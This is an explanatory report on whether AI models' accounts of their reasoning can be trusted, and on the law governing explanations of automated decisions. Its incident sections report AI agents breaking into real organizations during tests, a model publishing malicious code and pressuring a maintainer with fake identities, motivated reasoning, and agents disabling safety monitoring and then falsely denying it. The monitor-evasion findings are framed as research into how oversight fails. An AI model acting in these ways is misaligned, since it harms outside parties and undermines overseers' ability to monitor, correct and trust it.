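In two sets of tests, Astra's reasoning did not disclose what had influenced its answers. In one of them, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent medical argument. Chen's team had found the same problem with hints in far less capable models. Astra's final answers to the health questions did cite the patient's opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Across all the tests, a monitor that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, while one that also saw the reasoning generally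 did worse. The monitor was itself GPT-5.6 Sol, which may be better at interpreting reasoning in its own style.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, because its other tests suggested that the model respects security and safety restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. But worse monitoring can offset better behavior. Suppose one model misbehaves ten times in 10,000 tasks and its monitor misses 10% of cases, so one goes unnoticed. If its successor misbehaves only five times but the monitor misses 40%, two go unnoticed. A lower flag count is also harder to interpret when the model has become harder to monitor.

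The UK AI Security Institute tested how well Astra can solve competition mathematics problems without writing anything down. Astra's 50% time horizon, the measure METR uses for software tasks, was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, but that alone would not easily explain an almost ninefold difference.

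Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November, is much better at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. These results don't refute the argument of Korbak and colleagues, but they reduce the number of tasks it covers. GPT-5.6 Sol would usually have had to write out its reasoning to solve a problem that takes a person 20 minutes, while Astra can probably solve more than half of such problems without doing so. The argument still seems to hold for tasks that Astra can't do without written reasoning, since OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs inside unrelated text.

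OpenAI gives people outside the company summaries of the reasoning instead of the original text, and in the institute's tests up to 80% of the summaries were missing during long simulated cyberattacks. The institute also found that Astra's original reasoning is more compressed than its predecessors' and contains more phrases whose meaning is unclear.

### Asking a model about its own activations

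A model's account would be more trustworthy if the model could observe some of its own internal state. People are often poor at this, like the shoppers who praised identical stockings, but a model might be better or worse. Researchers can test this directly by putting a known concept into a model's activations and asking whether the model detects it.

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted concepts into the activations of several Claude models. To isolate a concept such as "all caps", Lindsey recorded the activations for a prompt written in capital letters and subtracted those for an ordinary prompt. If the two sets of activations were (4, 2) and (1, 2), the difference would be (3, 0). Lindsey then added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, which inserted the concept even though no word of the conversation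 referred to it.

Lindsey told the model that someone might have inserted a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. In some trials, nothing had been inserted. The model succeeded only if it noticed the insertion and named the concept. In the clearest cases, it reported an insertion before the concept had affected anything it wrote, so it couldn't have worked out the answer from its own odd wording.

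Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named an inserted concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey chose the right layer and strength. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) puts their rate of false alarms at about zero. A correct report was therefore good evidence of an insertion, but a denial was only weak evidence that there had been none. For example, suppose a model is given 100 trials with an inserted concept and 100 without. If it names the concept in 20 trials and denies any insertion in the other 180, then 80 of its 180 denials, or 44%, are wrong.

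Researchers soon repeated the experiment on open models and found signs of the same ability, but the results depend heavily on the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that giving Meta's Llama-70B a document about introspection reduced its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, while the same kind of document helped a Qwen model. An ability to introspect that weakens this much after an explanation of introspection would be strange, and it would be an unreliable basis for an audit.

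*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) examined the wrong guesses and concluded that models can detect that something has happened without being able to identify it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that models often fall back on common words when asked to name the concept. The detection effect persisted after controlling for a general tendency to answer yes.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that models detect insertions but questions whether this counts as introspection. A model might represent its own state as a state, which is what people usually mean by introspection. Or an insertion might disturb the model's processing, and the model might have a way to report disturbances. Similarly, a driver who feels the steering wheel shake can correctly report that something is wrong without knowing anything about the engine.

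Training can greatly improve performance. A Qwen model trained by Rivera and Africa detected 95.5% of insertions and named 71.2% of concepts it had not seen in training, with no false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* takes this as a sign that models have more of the ability than they normally show. *Can LLMs Introspect?* replies that the training may have installed a new mechanism for this one task. The difference may not matter to someone who wants a useful tool, but it matters a lot to anyone who hopes the trained model will also give accurate accounts of other things.

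None of these experiments involved asking a model why it did something. Noticing an inserted concept is much simpler than identifying which of thousands of influences led to a decision, and the best untrained models noticed the concept one time in five.

### What would settle the question

Faithfulness rates vary with the model, the kind of influence and the definition of an admission, so no single rate will settle whether people can trust these accounts. A more specific result would be more useful, such as a finding that when an email influences a certain agent's choice of supplier, a monitor reading the agent's reasoning detects the influence 95% of the time. To establish this, researchers would have to plant the influence in realistic work, have people check a sample of the AI judges' verdicts, and repeat the test for each new model. They would also need to test whether the agent can do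 the same work without written reasoning. If it can, a high detection rate may reflect only the agent's tendency to mention such influences, which the next model might lack.

Korbak and colleagues suggest comparing the words that a monitor considers important with evidence from inside the network. Anthropic already uses this approach to look for one influence, the model's recognition that it is being tested. In its tests of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored whether this recognition had shaped one of the model's choices. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached the threshold, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, but objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how, or how much, the recognition changed the model's behavior.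 An experiment comparing the model's choices with and without the recognition would show this.

Investigators can test the stated reason for a single act. Suppose an agent deletes backups and writes in its reasoning that the disk was almost full. They could restore the system to the moment before the deletion and run the agent 100 times with the disk almost full and 100 times with plenty of space. If it deletes the backups 90 times in the first case and 5 times in the second, lack of space was a cause. If the counts are 90 and 88, the stated reason made almost no difference.

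Investigators can test a model's account of its reasons by changing a possible cause and rerunning the model to see whether its behavior changes. This requires a saved copy of the system, the same version of the model, and an agent that doesn't behave differently because it recognizes a test. The test can't show that the account is complete, because investigators can vary only the causes they think of. Methods that read activations, such as natural language autoencoders, could help them find others to test.

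## What investigators could establish after AI systems misbehaved in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its own models had broken into other organizations' computers. Its investigators had the transcripts and the weights, and they could rerun copies of the models, which is far more than most investigators will be able to do. They published two explanations six weeks apart, and in the second they withdrew much of the first.

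The break-ins happened during capture-the-flag exercises, which test hacking ability by having a model search a practice network for a hidden piece of text. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access. Because of a misconfiguration it did have access, and four models ended up attacking real organizations:

- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user records and deleted an account.
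- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated system after its practice target shut down. It stopped when it recognized the name of a real company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried eight times to give up the task. The command for giving up didn't work, and the model entered an outside machine.

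### Two explanations, six weeks apart

On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as intended. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were part of a simulation. The company was also somewhat reassured that the research model, its newest, had stopped by itself.

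A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still blamed the test setup but added two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, confirmed this diagnosis, though it called the first fault "biased reasoning", meaning that the models read evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on. Anthropic now thought it had been wrong to make strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

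The September assessment also added the fourth incident, which dated from January. The July search had relied on an AI agent to go through about 141,000 transcripts, and it had missed a set of them. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged. It found nothing else as severe, but that result depends partly on one Claude model noticing another's misconduct, and similar models tend to make similar mistakes.

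Investigators could rarely reproduce the encouraging observation about the research model either. When they reran the model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each block of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 500 actions 94% of the time. If the chances were not independent, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

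### What the transcripts and follow-up questions showed

The transcripts record each model's written reasoning, its commands and the replies it received. Investigators could use them to establish what had happened, in what order, and what reasons the models gave. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and not okay. It then decided it was probably in a simulation. When security scanners installed the package, it took them for participants in the exercise.

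To test whether this was an honest mistake, the investigators showed each reply from the incident, by itself, to fresh copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies classified 79% of the replies as real. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated the evidence as real in only 1% of cases. It had treated the evidence as simulated in 72% and had not addressed the question in 27%.

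This comparison is a little unfair to the model, because the fresh copies had not read the instruction saying there was no internet access. Someone with good reason to expect a simulation should discount some evidence against it. Suppose the model began 99% sure it was in a simulation, and each piece of evidence was ten times as likely on the real internet. It should still have been 91% sure after one piece, but only 9% sure after three independent pieces. The instruction can therefore explain the first few misreadings, but it hardly explains why the model kept misreading such evidence for hundreds of actions.

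The investigators also paused copies of the run at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250 the share had fallen to about 15%, and it was near zero when the model published the package. If the model had simply been learning from evidence, the share should have risen. Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when told that its operators wouldn't see the answer, in 27% of cases compared with 13%.

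Opus 4.7 had a different reason. Asked whether its target was a real company, it answered yes 89% of the time, but it also claimed to have authorization 75% of the time, mostly guessing that the organizers had made an arrangement with the company. When investigators asked exactly who had given permission, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

These are reason explanations, and the evidence for them comes from the models themselves. Anthropic found that the models' answers changed with the phrasing of the question, but it says it still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This preference is surprising because the company had been misled in July by taking written reasoning at face value.

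### What edited reruns showed

The investigators also reran the models from edited transcripts, starting just before a harmful action. This test doesn't depend on a model's honesty. For Opus 4.7, the results were clear:

| Change to the transcript | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 still accessed the real company's systems |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was real and years old | 67% |
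| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of them only reading |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

This shows what in the input mattered, and it supports the model's own account. Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so more proof of that changed nothing, but doubts about permission mattered a lot.

With Mythos 5, the reruns undermined the July explanation. When the investigators added signs that the internet was real, the share of reruns in which the model said it was or might be real while deciding to publish the package rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If the model had attacked only because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common. The model stopped publishing by the original route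 only when told outright that the host was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the action, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came in between. Anthropic suspects that momentum from the model's earlier turns also shaped how it read new evidence.

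The reruns also have weaknesses. They start partway through a transcript, so the model may just be continuing the bad behavior already in it. In the longer reruns, another Claude model made up the replies from outside systems, and AI graders classified most of the results. Anthropic therefore puts more weight on differences between conditions than on any single percentage.

### What the activations added

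The investigators could not tell from questions or reruns whether Mythos 5 privately doubted that it was in a simulation, so they used natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into prose. Mythos 5 had referred to its environment as simulated during 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the autoencoders' prose described something as real when the model's own text at that point did not. The investigators also used a tool that compares an activation with the average activation preceding a given word. They found traces of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

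Anthropic calls these results only weakly suggestive and inconclusive on their own. In one published example, the tool produced the phrase "a real Stripe Checkout page loaded", which might mean only that the payment page worked. It would help to know how often the tool produces the word "real" when a model is in a simulation, but the assessment doesn't include that figure.

The tool also described 103 of Mythos 5's 2,430 answers to questions (4%) as rationalizations, for example as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was in fact writing an argument that its situation was simulated, so the tool may have been describing the text rather than a hidden motive. The investigators had a better control for the research model. The signal appeared in 10 of the 210 answers in which that model said it would stop for a real target but carried on anyway, and they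 found no reliable sign of it in answers where the model did stop.

All this evidence concerns what a model represented, so it bears on why the model acted. The assessment does not trace the steps by which any model chose to attack, and the mechanism behind these acts remains unknown. Any conclusion about whether Mythos 5 knew it was harming real people is still an inference, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it would mean for a model to believe that.

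### A partial explanation from training

Anthropic also looked for an explanation in the model's training and found no single root cause. Mild forms of biased reasoning, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically within the rules, appeared in about 2–3% of Mythos 5's training episodes but did not become more common as training went on. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying the setting was simulated. It was right that the setting was simulated, which may have taught it to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure.

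The investigators found that one of Anthropic's decisions probably made things worse. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practiced on tasks that were impossible to complete properly and was rewarded for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other, which employees found much more usable. The released version had done slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within the normal variation between training runs.

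It now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, the investigators took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further with more tasks of this kind. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), fell from about 5.2 to about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The tasks therefore reduced a tendency that was already there. The origin of that tendency is still unclear, whereas OpenAI could trace its goblins to a particular reward.

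### Outside investigators and their access

All the evidence so far comes from Anthropic, whose models did the damage. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its interpretation of the worst incident, and it signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement's first term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026.

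METR's other work shows how much the terms can vary. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it made no redactions. When METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company did redact evidence, but METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR has published one investigation of an incident from that summer, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It concerns the breach at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack over several days.

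METR can question a company and publish a judgment, but it cannot impose a penalty. By Bovens's definition, its reviews can inform a court or regulator but not replace one.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident between July 25 and 28, though this time it had deliberately given the agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

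AISI's first report gave several causes, including a hard task, instructions that sometimes made it look impossible, and no explicit ban on deceiving people. But the agent also behaved this way in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the task as intended. The institute therefore investigated the model too, as *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes.

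On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work so far and continues from it. The investigators edited the summary that Mythos 5 would have had just before submitting the malicious code, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either asked the model about the plan or let it continue in a simulation. When asked, it said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope once the summary had about four additions. In the simulation, it still attacked every time with all 16. When the investigators also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

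So the model's actions didn't match its answers, and five other models showed the same mismatch less severely. Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real. One was that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant proved the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human programmers keep such files. Every invalid argument they found favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Incompetence alone should have produced some errors in the other direction, so they too concluded that Mythos 5 had engaged in motivated reasoning, probably to finish its task.

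They based their case on behavior, written reasoning and answers to questions, and did not use activations. Their case is good evidence that investigators can reach this diagnosis without white-box methods, though the two teams shared findings as they worked and so were not fully independent.

AISI and Anthropic disagree about how to explain the newer models' results. In AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Anthropic, whose own simulations also show a large improvement, thinks better training caused it. AISI cannot rule out that the newer models just recognize alignment tests more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the same disagreement appears in Anthropic's separate assessment of the AISI incident.

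White-box methods could help settle this dispute. If Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test recognition in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the models' behavior in AISI's scenarios would show fairly directly which side is right.

### OpenAI's unexplained cases and the Medicare breach

By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI described two more, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In both, an agent took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

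The company therefore knew which instructions came before the act, but not why the agent acted. Its guess resembles Anthropic's diagnosis of recklessness, but a determined agent and an agent that wants to avoid oversight could both switch off a monitor. Rerunning the episode with edits could help tell the two apart, because an agent that was only determined should leave the monitor on when it isn't in the way. The agent's false denial is a reason not to settle the question by asking it.

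The obstacle in the Medicare breach was much simpler: the Australian government did not learn until September that in June an OpenAI agent had broken into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

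Until September, no Australian minister, regulator or court knew there was anything for OpenAI to explain, so none could ask for an explanation. Even a complete trace of the agent's computation, stored on OpenAI's servers, would not have helped them. Late discovery can also keep outsiders from asking for an explanation. Anthropic told the organizations affected by its first three incidents within days of finding them, but the earliest dated from April, and the first two organizations it reached had noticed nothing.

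### What the explanations changed

The July explanation alone would have been enough to justify many of the fixes. Anthropic and AISI both tightened control of internet access and introduced monitoring that can stop a running test. Anthropic also asks its partners to check that every exercise has a solution and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), because the old wording made a factual claim that turned out to be false.

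Other changes depended on the second diagnosis. Anthropic added tests for biased reasoning and recklessness before release, and it is expanding the training that rewards a model for accepting failure. It also found that an AI monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning referred to a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the attack as harmless. With the written reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning from every transcript would not solve the problem, because the monitor caught the research model only where that model's reasoning mentioned the harm.

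None of these changes needed the evidence from activations. To decide what to fix, it was enough to know that Mythos 5 carried on when the evidence against a simulation got stronger, whatever it believed. The unanswered question of what it believed matters more for predicting how such a model would act in a situation unlike these, because a model that knowingly harms people to complete a task is more dangerous than one that deceives itself.

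It is too early to say whether the second diagnosis has made later models safer. Anthropic was not tracking biased reasoning closely before the incidents, so it attributes the lower rates of it in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 to training changes made for other reasons. The later Opus 5.5 did not deliver malicious code in any of AISI's scenarios, but in reruns of the original incident it showed more suspicion that someone was testing its alignment.

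## What the law requires when an automated decision is challenged

Anthropic's investigators could rerun copies of their own models with edited transcripts. Someone refused a loan by an automated system can't do anything like that, and learns only what the law makes the lender disclose. Several of the main rules in Europe and the United States require the lender to tell her truthfully what counted against her, but none entitles her to a trace of the computation.

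### The smallest change that would reverse a refusal

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions. Such an explanation describes a change to a person's data that would have led to a different result if everything else had stayed the same. For example, a lender might tell an applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have approved her loan if she had earned £45,000.

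Suppose a lender takes an applicant's income in thousands of euros, subtracts half her debts in thousands, and approves scores of 30 or more. An applicant with an income of €32,000 and debts of €12,000 scores 32 − 6 = 26. The lender would have approved her if her income had been €4,000 higher or her debts €8,000 lower. Telling her either of these gives her something to aim for, and she may also notice that the lender has recorded her income wrongly.

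Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest change that reverses the decision. They measure the size of a change from the real data *x* to altered data *x*′ as

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median distance of people's values from the median for item *k*. If that is €8,000 for income and €4,000 for debts, the change in income has size 0.5 and the change in debts has size 2, so the lender would mention income. If debts typically varied by €20,000, the change in debts would have size 0.4, and the lender would mention debts instead. The explanation therefore depends partly on a choice the applicant never sees, which is one reason to give her several counterfactuals.

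Even several true counterfactuals can leave out an important reason for a refusal. A second lender might use the same formula but subtract four points from anyone in the applicant's postcode, and approve scores of 26 or more. She would score 22, and again need €4,000 more income or €8,000 less debt. Both lenders could send her the same letter, but the second would have approved her if she had lived in another postcode.

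Wachter and colleagues found a similar problem in a small neural network that predicted law students' grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. For each of five students, they worked out a counterfactual, meaning a change to the student's data that would have produced an average prediction. The counterfactuals for the two Black students included being white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. Those for the three white students changed only the exam score, so they gave no sign that race mattered. The researchers warn that a counterfactual that leaves out race is not evidence that race was irrelevant. They think large-scale statistics are probably the best way to find systematic bias.

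### Europe's right to an explanation

In 2017 Wachter and colleagues wrote that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The EU's highest court has since ruled that it does. In that case, an Austrian phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as too weak. But Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. The company also told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

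A Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what CK needed. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. The Vienna court then asked the EU court how much of this the GDPR required.

The Court of Justice of the EU, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), recognized "a genuine right to an explanation as to the functioning of the mechanism" behind an automated decision. The judges required the company to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, not the steps inside a network, clearly enough for CK to understand which of her data it had used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But a company can't refuse to explain a system because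 it is complex. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. That is a counterfactual explanation, and it can conceal the same things as other counterfactual explanations.

The company must describe what it "actually applied", so the law requires its explanation to be faithful. If a lender asked a language model why it had refused someone and forwarded the reply, that explanation might be as false as Claude's claim that it had carried the one when adding. CK could tell that something was wrong because the explanation contradicted the refusal, but a false explanation that fitted the refusal would have been much harder to detect.

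Judges or regulators may be able to detect a mismatch between a company's explanation and its formula by comparing the two. A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake, but the EU court ruled that such a blanket exclusion is unlawful. The process can take a long time. The EU ruling came more than five years after an Austrian court found, in 2019, that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law.

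The right mainly covers decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly serious effects. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the same court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A bank therefore can't avoid the duty just by having an employee sign the refusal. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU is still negotiating amendments to the GDPR.

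### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which dates from the 1970s, a lender that refuses an application must generally notify the applicant within 30 days and either give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender can't just say that her score was too low. The official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. If the age of her car was a main reason, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

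The commentary also suggests how to find the main reasons in a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose a US lender used the first formula above, in dollars, and people who just passed had average incomes of $33,000 and debts of $6,000:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
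|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 32 | 33 | 1 |
| Debts | −6 | −3 | 3 |
| Total | 26 | 30 | 4 |

By this method, her debts are the main reason for the refusal, although the smallest change that would have reversed it was to her income. Both explanations are true, but they use different comparisons. US law doesn't require the notice to include how much less debt would have been enough, so it may be less useful to her when she applies again. A neural network doesn't give separate points for each factor, so the lender has to estimate how much each one contributed, and different methods can give different results.

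In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, stated in a circular that a lender can't avoid explaining a refusal by saying that its algorithm is too complex to understand. In 2023 it added that if an algorithm refuses someone credit because of her profession, telling her that her projected income is insufficient will probably not satisfy the law. Such circulars give only the bureau's reading of the law, and the bureau can withdraw its guidance, as it did with 67 documents in May 2025. The duty to explain a refusal doesn't depend on that guidance, because it comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B.

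This duty achieves some of what Rudin wanted from a ban on black boxes, because a lender may use an opaque model only if it can identify the main reasons for each refusal.

### A secret risk score in Wisconsin

US courts have demanded less of a risk score used in criminal sentencing. In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors had connected the car to a drive-by shooting, which Loomis denied taking part in. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, the commercial tool that Rudin criticizes, and they rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he couldn't challenge the scores' accuracy because the tool's maker kept its method secret.

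In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into his risk scores, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Sentencing reports that include the scores must also warn judges that the company that produces them has not disclosed how it weighs the factors, that the scores are based on data about groups, and that some studies have questioned whether they treat minority offenders fairly. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

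Checking the inputs is a weak safeguard. The loan applicant could confirm that the second lender had her income, debts and postcode right, and still not learn that her postcode had taken four points off her score. The warnings don't help much either, because a judge who knows only that a score might be biased can't tell how far to adjust it, or in which direction. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case. The Wisconsin court could have dealt with the secrecy by having judges examine the method in private, as the EU court later did.

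### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Three of its articles bear directly on a refused loan:

- Under the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, the organization using a system must be able to interpret its output. The system must come with instructions that cover its accuracy, its known risks and, where relevant, how to collect and read its logs.
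- Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it.
- Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements.

The amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed Articles 13 and 14. They now apply to stand-alone systems such as credit scoring from December 2, 2027, and to AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028.

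The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the postponement doesn't cover Article 86, which is in a different part of the Act, so the article has formally applied since August 2, 2026. But it concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules that class credit scoring as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Until then, a lender could argue that Article 86 doesn't yet cover any system, though it is unclear whether a court would agree.

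Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, argues that the article's practical effect may be limited because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. It could still help when a human makes the decision based on an AI system's output, which the GDPR right may not cover. Another weakness is that Article 86 is not among the many duties for which the Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, so the penalty for breaking it depends on each member state.

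Human oversight can matter more than an explanation. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) describes the arrest of Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025, after facial recognition software had linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota. She spent more than five months in jail, although she had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. The police don't know exactly how the software matched her, but an officer would have found the mistake anyway by checking where she was. The manufacturer itself says that police must corroborate its results independently. Article 14 would require a system that lets people make such checks, but the officer would still have to make them.

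### When an AI product injures someone

The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with opacity differently, by making some things easier to prove. It treats software, including AI, as a product and holds manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not at fault. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help the loan applicant. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people, but not for the money they lose. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses caused by its AI agent.

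Suppose an app recommends 40 units of insulin to a patient who normally takes four, and she ends up in the hospital. She would normally have to prove that the app was defective and that the defect caused her injury. The directive makes this easier in four steps:

1. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
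2. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the app was defective.
3. If she still faces excessive difficulty because of technical complexity, but shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it.
4. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would have to explain how an AI system works internally to prove causation, which it treats as such a complexity. The patient therefore doesn't need to know why the app recommended 40 units. If the manufacturer doesn't know either, it will find the presumption hard to rebut. This gives manufacturers a financial reason to keep good records and perhaps to pay for interpretability research.

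Opacity could still help the manufacturer avoid liability. Unless the member state has removed this defense, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The manufacturer's own ignorance is not enough. The defense might still cover a flaw in a large network that no existing method could have found, though better inspection tools would make it harder to use.

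The directive applies to products marketed after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A claimant generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. If her country misses the deadline, its courts will have to apply the old national law, interpreting it as consistently with the directive as they can. Patients with the same injury could therefore for a while have different rights depending on where they live.

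A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims, including some claims of discrimination. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with AI agents have brought new calls for such a law. European lawmakers are split over it, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

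### Reasons, records, oversight and proof

These rules require different things of the people who use or make AI systems:

| Rule | What it mainly requires |
|---|---|
| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Reasons: how the company actually used the person's data |
| US credit law | Reasons: the main factors behind a refusal |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Reasons: the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
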